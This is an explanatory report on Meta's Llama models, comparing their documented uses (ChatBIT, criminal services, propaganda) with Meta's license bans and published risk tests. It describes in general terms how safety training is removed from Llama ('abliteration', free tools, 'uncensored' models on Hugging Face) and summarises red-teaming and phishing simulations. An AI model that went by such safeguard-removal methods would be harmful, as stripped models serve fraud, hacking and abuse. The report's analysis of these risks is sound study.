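# How Llama was used after release, compared with the risks Meta predicted

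## Llama's releases and the license terms on its use

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that generate text by predicting one word after another, made by Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta offered the first version to researchers in February 2023 and later versions to almost anyone who wanted a copy. Reports have since tied Llama to Chinese military research, criminal hacking services, sexual role-play services and a Russian network of fake news sites, while US and allied defense bodies use it with Meta's approval. Meta has also published tests and statements about the harm its models might do. Whether Meta anticipated these uses in them is a separate question from whether the uses broke its rules, since a license can forbid something whose danger nobody has measured.

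### What a download hands over

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A fairly short piece of ordinary software uses the finished weights to answer requests. OpenAI keeps the weights of its main ChatGPT models on servers it controls. Every question passes through those servers, so the company can log it, refuse it or close the user's account. Open weights are weights that a developer publishes for download. Anyone who downloads them can change the model and run it on their own hardware with no connection to the developer.

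The most common change people make to Llama is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, specialized dataset, such as medical records or legal opinions. This costs very little compared with the original training, because the model can already process language and needs training only in the specialty. People also merge models by combining their weights, and compress them by storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. A model made in any of these ways is a derivative. Stanford researchers made an early one, Alpaca, by fine-tuning the first LLaMA to follow instructions.

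Meta publishes Llama in two forms: a pre-trained model for general use and an "instruct" or "chat" model fine-tuned for dialogue. The chat model's training includes examples that teach it to refuse dangerous requests. An uncensored version answers them anyway. People make uncensored versions either by training the pre-trained model for dialogue without the refusals or by removing the refusals from the chat model. One removal technique, "abliteration", finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. Removing refusals no longer takes much skill. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, describes free software that does this to a Llama model without specialist hardware. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) explains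 that the resulting models carry tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" and "heretic" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the company has no access to what people type into a downloaded Llama model or what the model produces, because whoever runs the model decides where it runs and who sees the text. Meta also cannot recall or disable a downloaded copy, and releasing a safer version does not change the copies people already have. For example, Llama 3.1 70B no longer seems to be available through Meta's own download process, and Meta now directs people who ask for it to its replacement, Llama 3.3 70B. Existing copies of the older model still work as before.

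### The releases

The number after a model's name usually gives its size in billions of parameters. Larger models are generally more capable and need more expensive hardware.

| Release | Date | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Who could obtain it | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | Researchers whom Meta approved one by one; anyone, after the leak a week later | Noncommercial research license |
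| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | Anyone who accepted the license, except the very largest companies | Llama 2 Community License |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8, 70 | As for Llama 2 | Llama 3 Community License |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | As for Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 Community License |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 109 (Scout), 400 (Maverick) | As for Llama 2, but with no license for people and companies based in the EU | Llama 4 Community License |

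Meta released the first LLaMA for research. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times larger. A university laboratory or a determined hobbyist could run a model that small. The paper also reports promising early results from fine-tuning on instructions, so Meta knew from the start that people could turn these models into something closer to a chatbot.

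The controls on access lasted about a week. CyberScoop reported that somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and that the model then spread through torrents, which let users pass files directly to one another with no central host to shut down. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company shares such models with researchers to help evaluate them. The newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out the irony that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers kept to the rules. The Stanford team behind Alpaca, for instance, held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta.

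The leak drew attention in Congress in June. In *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter*, Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about possible spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment, and asked how Meta had assessed the risk before release and what it had done to prevent abuse. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 without requiring approval of individual researchers. Downloaders had to supply contact details and accept the license. Only very large companies had to ask Meta for permission. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, written for the Korean operator's own developers, puts the threshold at 700 million monthly users.

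Meta calls these models open source in its publicity, but its FAQ describes the license as a "bespoke commercial license". Under the usual definition, an open-source license may not discriminate against particular users or purposes. *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a post on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, objects in particular to the exclusion of Europeans in the Llama 4 license. The exclusion applies to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, so it covers both Llama 4 models. Europeans may still use products that others have built on them.

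Meta has since moved on to a family of models named Muse. In 2026 it released the family's open-weight member, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, a standard software license with no list of forbidden uses. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed this as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old".

### What the license forbids

From Llama 2 onward, each license requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, Meta's list of banned uses. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* almost word for word. Users agree not to use the model, or allow others to use it, for four broad kinds of activity.

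Meta's terms prohibit using Llama to break the law or violate other people's rights. This includes terrorism, human trafficking, sexual violence, sexual solicitation and the exploitation of children, including the creation of child sexual abuse material. It also includes malware, other malicious code and anything else that could disable or interfere with a computer system. The terms also ban activities that present "a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals", including military uses, warfare, nuclear applications, espionage, weapons and the operation of critical infrastructure. They prohibit intentional deception, which covers fraud, disinformation, spam, impersonation, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human writing. Anyone who builds on Llama must disclose its known dangers to end users.

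Some of the cases fall less clearly under these bans than one might expect. Meta placed military use under a heading about death and bodily harm, and neither the policy nor the FAQ defines "military". The ban could cover anything an army does with Llama, or only work that could get somebody hurt, which might leave out a chatbot that helps officers with paperwork. The first reading seems more natural given wording such as "military, warfare", but the text does not rule out the second. The ban applies regardless of the user's nationality, and the policy has no clause against users from China or any other country, though the license separately requires compliance with trade laws. Meta has since made an exception for US and allied defense.

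The policy also covers only some sexual content. It bans child abuse material, the illegal distribution of obscene material to minors, and the failure to check ages where the law requires it. It does not ban erotic fiction or sexual role-play between an adult and a chatbot. A service offering either one breaks the policy if it depicts children or skips a legally required age check, but otherwise probably complies.

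Meta's rule on disinformation, by contrast, is very broad. The FAQ defines the term as false or inaccurate information, or information presented so as to lead to a false conclusion, that "is intended to (or does) mislead or deceive". Read literally, this definition includes honest mistakes. It clearly covers a network that invents news stories on purpose.

Meta's use policies for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not ban removing the models' safety training, and the copy of its *USE POLICY* for Llama 3.1 contains no such ban either. Meta added one with Llama 3.2, which it released in September 2024. The *USE POLICY* for that model forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", and Meta kept the ban for Llama 4. Making an uncensored version of Llama 3.2 or Llama 4 therefore breaks the policy, but making one of Llama 2 in 2023 did not by itself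 do so.

Llama's license terms also apply to derivatives. In the Llama 2 license, Meta (2023) requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Law-abiding developers comply. For example, the developers of Bode, a fine-tuned Llama 2, published Meta's list of prohibited uses as the *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*. The Llama 4 license also requires products built on the model to display the words "Built with Llama". If everyone followed these rules, derivatives would be easy to trace, but someone selling malware tools has already broken a more serious clause and is unlikely to add the label.

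The first LLaMA's license limited the weights to research and ruled out commercial use, according to descriptions such as the one in the survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024). These descriptions do not establish whether the license also prohibited specific applications, such as military work. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that Llama 2's list of prohibited uses applied to anything built on the first release, or that every noncommercial use was allowed.

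Meta may also make exceptions to these bans. It invites researchers, government agencies and others whose plans the policy prohibits to write in, and promises to consider their requests case by case. An outsider who sees a prohibited use therefore cannot entirely rule out that Meta permitted it.

### What Meta can do about a violation

Meta cannot see how people use a downloaded model, so it depends on others to notice violations before it can act on them. The Llama 3 policy gives an e-mail address for reporting violations and unlicensed use. In practice, a violation becomes known when the people responsible publish a paper about it, or when a journalist or security firm traces a product back to Llama.

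Meta can end the license once it learns of a breach. According to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, a third-party summary of the Llama 3 terms, any breach is grounds for termination, after which the user must delete the weights and all derivatives. The terms do not specify whether the user first gets a chance to fix the breach. Disputes over Llama 2 go to the courts of California, under the license text on Meta's download page. These terms are a real threat to a company with customers and assets in the United States. It is hard to see what they would achieve against a military institute in Beijing or an anonymous seller on a criminal forum, since neither has much reason to comply with Meta's demand to delete the model.

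Meta can also enforce its copyright through the websites that host copies. Within weeks of the leak, Meta (2023) sent the code-sharing site GitHub a notice against llama-dl, a project that it accused of helping people download the weights. Because the notice alleged that most copies of the project also infringed, GitHub applied it to the whole network of 403 repositories. Hugging Face received a similar request, which staff member osanseviero posted publicly in *Legal issue(s)* while the company investigated. Both requests could make the weights harder to find on a well-known site, but neither could affect the torrents.

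According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the Heretic project, which makes a tool for removing safety training, said in May 2026 that it had taken down all its Llama derivatives after a legal notice from a firm representing Meta. The account comes from the project's own post and includes no statement from Meta, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Meta got the uncensored models removed from the pages the project controlled. The tool itself stayed available, and the project set up a mirror for it in Germany.

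Meta's rivals may be no more open about enforcement than Meta is. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. A developer that runs its own model can suspend a user's account, but Meta cannot do this to someone running a downloaded copy of Llama. There appears to be no public case in which Meta sued a user, or announced the end of a license, over what that user did with a copy, though it may have sent private warnings. Its publicly known actions all targeted people who were distributing Llama or its derivatives.

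## What Meta's risk assessments tested and predicted

The papers, model cards and policies that Meta published alongside its models are better evidence of what it expected than the bans in its license, which only list what users may not do. They include test results, such as how far volunteers got in a hacking exercise, and forecasts of what people will or could do with the model. For many uses, Meta published neither, though it may have run tests that it did not publish.

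Meta's reply to press reports about ChatBIT, a chatbot built by researchers tied to China's military, can't count as a prediction because it came after the chatbot was built.

### LLaMA and Llama 2

For the first LLaMA, Meta mostly tested what the model might produce by accident. *LLaMA* describes three main kinds of test. For toxicity, Meta's researchers had the model complete about 100,000 prompts and scored the results with an automated service from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The largest model averaged 0.128, which they considered comparable to other published results. Asking it to be polite and respectful raised the score slightly, to 0.141. For bias, they compared how likely the model found stereotyped and non-stereotyped versions of the same sentence. It did about as well as GPT-3 on average and worse on religion. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to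 elicit common misconceptions. The largest LLaMA answered 57% truthfully, against 28% for GPT-3.

Meta's announcement of LLaMA listed the "potential for generating misinformation" as a known issue, alongside bias and toxicity. The LLaMA paper tested for this with TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model gets facts wrong when asked a sincere question. A model could score perfectly and still write a convincing false news story on request, so the result is little evidence of how useful LLaMA would be to a propagandist. The paper's safety tests did not cover hacking, weapons or military work either.

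Meta's researchers wrote that their tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks" of models like LLaMA. In the model card, a short document that describes a model and its intended use, Meta warned against building applications on LLaMA "without further risk evaluation and mitigation". That warning was sensible for approved researchers, but it had much less force once the weights leaked and anyone could ignore it.

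Meta examined deliberate misuse much more closely for Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on that model, describes red-teaming by more than 350 people, who tried to provoke harmful answers so that Meta could train the model to avoid them. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and misinformation on social media. They tried to get the model to help with criminal plans, human trafficking and controlled drugs, and to produce sexually explicit content, bad medical advice and private information. The published list of topics ends with "and more", so it may be incomplete.

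Meta tracked how many successful attacks each tester could write per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. Raters also judged the chat models' answers to nearly 2,000 hostile prompts and found violation rates similar to or lower than those of competing models.

These results describe the chat model with its safety training intact. On a standard toxicity test, Meta found that the pre-trained 70-billion-parameter model, which lacked that training, produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. An early chat version wrote a scam email asking for $10,000, and a later one refused the same request. The researchers cautioned that developers should add safety measures before deploying the pre-trained model, but they did not publish a comparable study of what people could do with Llama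 2 if they deliberately left those measures out.

The Llama 2 paper only briefly describes the tests most relevant to later misuse. Meta tested whether the model could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and reported that the findings were "marginal" and had been mitigated. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the model rarely answered such questions or answered them with information that was already easy to find.

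The researchers also predicted that people could use conversational AI for "nefarious purposes such as generating misinformation" or to look up information on bioterrorism and cybercrime. They said they had trained the model to avoid these topics. In one of their examples, Llama 2 declines to write even a silly guide arguing that the moon landing was faked. Meta therefore anticipated that people could use Llama 2 for propaganda, but it measured refusals rather than how much the model would help a propagandist.

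Five months later, Meta published a set of cybersecurity tests in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023). Seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families complied, on average, with 53% of requests for help with cyberattacks. The average includes OpenAI's models, so it isn't a score for Llama 2. The result seems to conflict with the earlier assurance about cyber weapons, but they could both be true if the models often complied but gave poor help. Counting refusals is therefore an incomplete way to assess danger.

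### Hacking tests on Llama 3

Meta began to test the quality of that help more directly in 2024. In April, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) published *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, which tested models including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They asked several models to write exploits, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and concluded that the models were not yet proficient.

The fullest assessment came that July with the models Meta released as Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is Meta's main paper on them, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the security tests in more detail. Both papers use the idea of uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had.

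To measure how much the 405-billion-parameter Llama helped people hack, Meta recruited 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that background. Each spent an hour using the web to attack a practice system, then an hour using the web and Llama to attack a different system of similar difficulty. With Llama, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge.

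Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama gave hackers no significant uplift over a search engine. They acknowledge that results varied so much between volunteers that the study could only have detected a large effect, so a 22% gain for novices may be real or may be noise. Everyone used Llama in the second session, so practice from the first could have made the model look more helpful than it was. Some second sessions also ran into volunteers' scheduled meetings, and the time pressure could have made it look less helpful. The study is decent evidence that Llama did not turn amateurs into capable hackers within an hour, but much weaker evidence about what a criminal could do with months to adapt the model.

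Meta also tested whether Llama could hack on its own. The researchers let it write and run commands on one machine to attack another, following the stages of a ransomware attack. Llama was good at finding open ports and network services. It sometimes identified weaknesses, but every attempt to exploit them failed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 20 runs for the 70-billion-parameter model and 23 for the 405-billion-parameter one. Wan and colleagues report 85 in total, which may include runs of other models they tested for comparison.

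From this, Wan and colleagues judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks with Llama 3 to be low. However, they had not tried fine-tuning the model for hacking or giving it more elaborate planning instructions, and they warned that skilled attackers who did so might have more success. The lack of fine-tuning limits the main finding, because it is one of the first things a serious user of open weights might try.

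Meta also simulated spear phishing, in which an attacker writes to a particular person to trick them into doing something harmful, such as opening a malicious file. Llama played the attacker and another language model played the victim. The researchers used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3, which follow instructions but lack the usual safety tuning. These versions were closer to the uncensored ones that people later shared online than the models used in most of the other tests.

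Four human graders rated a small sample of the conversations from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B averaged 2.62, and Mixtral 8x22B, another open-weight model, averaged 1.53. According to the automated judge, Llama 3 70B succeeded in 24% of its attempts and Llama 3 405B in 14%. It isn't clear why the larger model did worse. Simulated victims may not behave like real people, as Wan and colleagues note, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

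Meta's researchers thought that people could use Llama 3 to run moderately convincing phishing campaigns on a larger scale. They also thought it was unlikely to pose a greater risk than other models already available. A phishing gang's use of Llama would support the first prediction, but it would not show whether Llama posed a greater risk than other models.

Wan and colleagues advise companies that host Llama to monitor how customers use it and to run Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests and answers for harmful content. They say this can reduce the phishing risk from "benevolently hosted" models. It does not cover people who run criminal services on their own machines, because they have no reason to install the filter.

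### Weapons and child safety in the Llama 3 tests

Meta's study of chemical and biological weapons compared teams that used only the internet with teams that also had Llama 3. The model could search the web, run code and draw on a collection of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Each team of two had six hours to write a fictitious attack plan covering how to acquire an agent, produce it, turn it into a weapon and deliver it. Some teams had no formal scientific training and others had a moderate amount.

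Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored the plans for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. Meta reports no significant uplift, either across all the teams or when it separated them by model and type of weapon. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing the danger from such weapons.

Meta was right to give the model tools and scientific papers, since a determined attacker would probably do the same. Meta says it calculated in advance how many participants it needed, but it does not report the number of teams or their scores, so outsiders can't judge how large an effect the study might have missed. The task also ended with a written plan, so the study did not test whether Llama would help somebody fix a failed experiment in a laboratory.

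The information on child safety is more limited. Experts tried to make Llama 3 produce content that could put children at risk, and Meta used their findings to improve its training and tests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no failure rate for these sessions, but it does report results for the Llama Guard 3 filter. Compared with Llama without the filter, using it on both requests and answers reduced violations by 59% in the child sexual exploitation category and by 100% in the general sexual content category. These percentages don't show how often the unfiltered model failed.

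Meta knew that Llama might produce sexual material and had asked testers to look for it since Llama 2, but it did not publish an assessment of what would happen if companies built role-play services on versions without the safety training. Meta had also warned of misinformation in the Llama 2 paper, but its two uplift studies for Llama 3 dealt with hacking and with chemical and biological weapons. It published no equivalent study of whether Llama helps people write more persuasive false stories, or more of them at lower cost.

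Meta gave military work even less attention. Its weapons tests examined whether Llama could help someone make a few especially dangerous kinds of weapon or plan an attack with them. They did not cover intelligence analysis, battlefield planning, radar jamming or police surveillance. Meta's license banned military use and espionage, so the company had clearly considered these uses, but it published no estimate of how well Llama would perform in them.

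The Llama 3 researchers ended their discussion of safety by warning that malicious developers and users might find new ways around the model's safeguards and use it for "various nefarious usecases". The warning is true, but it is so broad that hardly any event could prove it wrong, so it is hard to give Meta much credit for predicting a particular misuse.

### The 2025 framework and Llama 4

In February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which sets general rules for deciding whether to release its most advanced models (Meta, 2025). The framework starts from catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent, such as a major cyberattack or an attack with biological weapons, and rates a model's risk by how much it would help somebody bring one about. If the model would not help significantly, Meta rates the risk as moderate and may release the model. If it would help significantly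 but not enough to carry out the attack, the risk is high and Meta keeps the model internal. If the model would uniquely enable the attack, the risk is critical and Meta stops development.

The framework is a decision rule and contains no test results for Llama, but it does show what Meta considered serious enough to block a release. The bar is very high. A model could produce thousands of fake news articles or help run an ordinary fraud and still qualify as moderate risk, because neither is a catastrophe as the framework defines it. This may be the right priority for a company with limited time to test, but it means that Meta's decision to publish a model is not evidence that it expected such uses to be rare. A later version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, added loss of human control over AI as a third kind of catastrophe, which did not give ordinary crime or propaganda any more weight.

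The model card for Llama 4, released two months after the framework, has a somewhat wider scope. In a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, Meta names three areas that it gave extra attention: dangerous materials (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), child safety, and help with cyberattacks. On cyberattacks, Meta concludes that Llama 4 does not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes. This claim is narrower than the Llama 3 finding on hackers, because an attack can do a lot of damage without being catastrophic.

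Meta also left some of the testing to developers. It tested Llama 4 with up to five images at a time, and its model card makes developers responsible for dealing with the risks of using more. This works for developers who want a safe product, but not for those whose product is meant to cause harm.

### What Zuckerberg predicted

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made bolder forecasts than the company's researchers did in "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", an open letter he published the day Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Much of the letter is about business and competition, but two of its arguments concern who would misuse open models and what would happen next.

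The first is about China. Zuckerberg argued that the United States could not keep its models from China by closing them, and that trying would only put America and its allies at a disadvantage. He said rival states are good at espionage, most technology companies are poorly protected against it, and a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal. He thought that if all models were closed, a few large companies and America's adversaries would most likely have the leading ones, while universities and small businesses would not.

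Zuckerberg's forecast was about what Chinese institutions would have had without Llama, not whether they would use it, so their use of it does not prove him right or wrong. A group's decision to download a free model does not show whether it could have stolen a closed one. Evidence against him would have to show that a Chinese group needed Llama and could not have stolen, bought or built something about as good.

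In his second argument, Zuckerberg accepted that bad actors working alone or in small groups might one day use AI to create new kinds of harm. He expected governments and big companies to hold them in check if everyone had access to models of a similar generation, because these larger institutions can afford far more computing power. He compared this to Meta's social networks, where the company uses its AI systems to catch less sophisticated attackers.

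Defenders' extra computing power helps only once they notice the misuse, and a privately run copy of Llama gives them little to notice. Some attacks are also easier to carry out than to stop. But most criminals eventually have to reach a victim, and a bank or an email provider may then detect them whatever model they used. Cases in which defenders did or didn't stop a small group using Llama are relevant to whether the extra computing power is enough.

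Zuckerberg also proposed that assessments of harm start with whether a model can facilitate more harm than a quick web search, because models learn largely from information already on the internet. Meta's researchers used much the same comparison in their uplift studies.

Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* that Zuckerberg now saw risks in releasing "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people. By August 2026 he was again arguing for wide distribution because he thought concentrated control of such systems would be worse, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A critic quoted in that article doubted that Meta or anyone else could control them. These statements are about systems well beyond Llama's capabilities, so the cases involving Llama can't show whether they are right.

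### Why use is different from uplift

Documented misuse may not contradict Meta's main findings, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps. One group uses a search engine and completes five steps on average, and a similar group uses Llama and also completes five. Everyone in the second group used Llama to attempt a crime, but the uplift is zero because they did no better than they would have without it.

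A news report that criminals use Llama shows that the use happened, and it may confirm a forecast that it would. It doesn't show how the same criminals would have done with other tools. That requires a comparison, such as an experiment or records of what a group could do before and after it adopted the model.

The answer also depends on the comparison. Suppose people complete five steps with web search, seven with Llama, and seven with a rival model that anyone can download. Llama then provides an uplift of two steps over web search and none over the rival. Meta compared Llama with the open web in its hacking study and with other available models in its conclusion on phishing. The comparison with other models is more favorable to any single developer, since each can point to the others. Its result can also change quickly as new models come out.

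How many people an attacker can reach matters, as well as whether a single attack succeeds. A fraudster who could already write a convincing email might use Llama to write ten thousand, or to write in a language they don't speak. The hacking study measured how many phases were completed and how long they took, and the weapons study scored the quality of plans. Neither was designed to detect somebody doing the same harm much more often for less money. This seems to me the largest gap between what Meta measured and how criminals and propagandists might be expected to benefit.

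If a group keeps using Llama when it has alternatives, that is weak evidence that Llama benefits the group, even if nobody has run an experiment. People usually adopt a tool because they find it useful, but the group may have picked Llama because it was free, or because a language model made its product sound more impressive to buyers.

### The four verdicts

Each case can end in one of four verdicts on a particular statement by Meta. A prediction is confirmed or contradicted, depending on the evidence. A risk that Meta assessed is untested if there is no public evidence about the result. A use is outside Meta's assessments if Meta had published no measurement or forecast of it beforehand, even if the license banned it.

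The first two verdicts require evidence about what Meta's statement covered. For example, misuse of Llama 2 can't contradict a test of Llama 3. Models derived from Llama are harder to judge. If somebody fine-tuned Llama 3 into an effective hacking tool, this would show that Meta's tests of the original model were a poor guide to what people could do with the weights, and it would confirm the warning by Wan and colleagues about fine-tuning. It would not show that Meta had misreported those tests.

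Some statements are also much easier to confirm than others. One example is enough to confirm that people "could" use a model for misinformation, and almost nothing could contradict it. A claim of no significant uplift is easier to disprove, so it would be more informative if it proved correct.

| Statement by Meta or Zuckerberg | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would contradict it |
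|---|---|---|
| People could use Llama 2 to generate misinformation (2023) | A documented case in which they did | Practically none |
| Llama 2 gives marginal help with making weapons (2023) | Tests showing that it adds little to public information | A weapon project that got substantial help from it |
| Llama 3 gives hackers no significant uplift over web search (2024) | Similar attackers doing about equally well with and without it | Similar attackers doing much better with it |
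| Llama 3 poses a low risk of autonomous cyberattacks (2024) | Repeated failures in realistic tests by others | Successful break-ins that it carried out without human direction |
| People could use Llama 3 to scale up phishing (2024) | A phishing campaign that used it for this | Practically none |
| Llama 3 gives no significant uplift in planning chemical or biological attacks (2024) | An independent comparison with the same result | An independent comparison showing clearly better plans |
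| Closing American models would not keep them from China (2024) | Chinese groups obtaining comparable closed models anyway | Chinese groups relying on open models because they could get nothing comparable |
| Larger institutions will check bad actors who have less computing power (2024) | Defenders using AI to find and stop small groups that misuse Llama | Small groups continuing to do serious harm despite such defenses |

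One case can lead to different conclusions about different predictions. A military project in China might be outside everything Meta's researchers tested but still be relevant to Zuckerberg's forecast about closed models. A criminal service might confirm that people would misuse Llama without testing the finding on uplift.

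## ChatBIT, the chatbot built by researchers tied to China's military

In 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built from one of Meta's Llama models to help with military intelligence. Two of them worked at institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on ChatBIT for the news agency Reuters on 1 November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Cheung (2024) published a longer analysis the same day, *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, for the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington. Some of the coverage was wrong about which version of Llama the researchers had used and how well ChatBIT performed. The error about the version matters most here because Meta's license and risk assessment differed between releases.

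### The researchers and their project

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ChatBIT as a tool for open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from public material such as news reports and academic papers. The term is unrelated to open-source software. Zhang Huaping and two co-authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT), and the chatbot is probably named after it. A fourth author was at Minzu University of China. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Geng was in its Military Science Information Research Center and Li in its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology.

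ChatBIT's purpose was plainly military, and two of the paper's authors were on the PLA's research staff. But most of the authors came from what *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, calls civilian universities, and the ChatBIT paper lists a grant from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation. It is therefore a little too strong to say that the Chinese military built ChatBIT.

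Language models hallucinate, meaning that they state false things fluently, and Zhang and colleagues considered the problem so severe that analysts could not use existing models directly for military intelligence. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records from the internet and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Meta model on them so that it would answer military questions better. Cheung's survey of Chinese methods mentions datasets built from classified documents, but he cites a paper on policing for that and is not describing ChatBIT's data.

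Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper in his account of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power, so the researchers probably used it. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. With LoRA, developers leave a matrix W as it is and add the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. If B is 5,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 5,000, they contain 80,000 numbers in total, and training adjusts only those.

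Nobody has reported what ChatBIT cost, but a similar project gives some idea. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes a chatbot that researchers from several universities made by fine-tuning the same size of LLaMA as ChatBIT used on about 70,000 conversations. The training cost around $300 and took a day on eight processors, or 192 processor-hours, compared with the 135,000 that LMSYS lists for Meta's original training of the model. If ChatBIT's training records were similar in length to Vicuna's, its developers probably also spent a tiny fraction of what Meta had spent.

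### Which Llama it was

Zhang and colleagues call their base model LLaMA-13B in both the Chinese and the English abstract. The name is ambiguous because Meta released a 13-billion-parameter model twice, first in LLaMA and then in Llama 2. In the copy of their Reuters story on the South African site Daily Maverick, Pomfret and Pang call the model "Llama 2 13B" and say Meta released it in February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out. The Taipei Times copy still has "Llama 2 13B" but gives no release date, and the Pakistan Today copy has "an earlier Llama 13B". Reuters seems to have corrected the name as it updated the story, although the Pakistan Today copy has no correction notice.

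Cheung is similarly inconsistent. He writes that the model "is based on Llama 2", but cites Meta's paper on the first LLaMA and gives the training data as one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). LMSYS gives the same figure for the first LLaMA. Haver, writing seven months later, calls the model Llama 13B. ChatBIT's researchers also chose to compare their model with Vicuna, a derivative of the first LLaMA, which would make sense if they had started from the first LLaMA too. They might have used the name "LLaMA" loosely, but the evidence strongly favors the first release.

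Cheung dates the paper to March 2024, while Pomfret and Pang say June, as does Haver. The journal, *National Defense Technology*, published it in the third issue of 2024, and its listing gives no month. June is probably right, because the journal comes out every two months and its third issue would normally appear then. Cheung may have read the issue number as a month. Llama 2 had been available for months by either date, so the timing doesn't help to identify the model. Both dates are before Zuckerberg's open letter of July 2024.

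### The license that applied

The first LLaMA's license, usually described as a noncommercial research license, did not allow research for an army, even by academics. In Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, as hosted by the software company Wind River, users agree not to use, modify or build on the model for "military purposes or in the service of nuclear technology". They also agree not to use it for surveillance.

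The first license bans any military purpose, so it is broader than the Llama 2 ban, which arguably leaves out military work that endangers nobody. The researchers might still have said that they were only running an experiment, since Meta expressly included research and development in its ban on surveillance but not in its ban on military purposes. However, the military ban covers modifying the model as well as using it, and they modified it to serve military intelligence.

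It isn't known how the researchers got the weights. Meta could have approved one of them as an academic, or they could have used a leaked copy. Unofficial copies were easy to find. One Hugging Face page, *llama 13b*, has shown 10,885 downloads in a month, though its uploader included a notice that only people with Meta's approval should use the weights. A team that took a leaked copy might never have agreed to the license. In that case it wouldn't have broken an agreement with Meta, but it would still have lacked Meta's permission to use the model.

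### How the researchers tested it

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B on questions about military knowledge. They scored both models with BLEU, developed for translation, and ROUGE, developed for summaries. These standard metrics count the words a model's answer shares with a reference answer, but they don't measure whether the answer is true.

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. BLEU combines matches of several lengths. In its usual form, it is

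BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

where p1 is the share of single words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference, p2 is the same share for pairs of words, and so on up to runs of four. BP is a penalty for short answers. It equals 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference, and gets smaller as the answer gets shorter.

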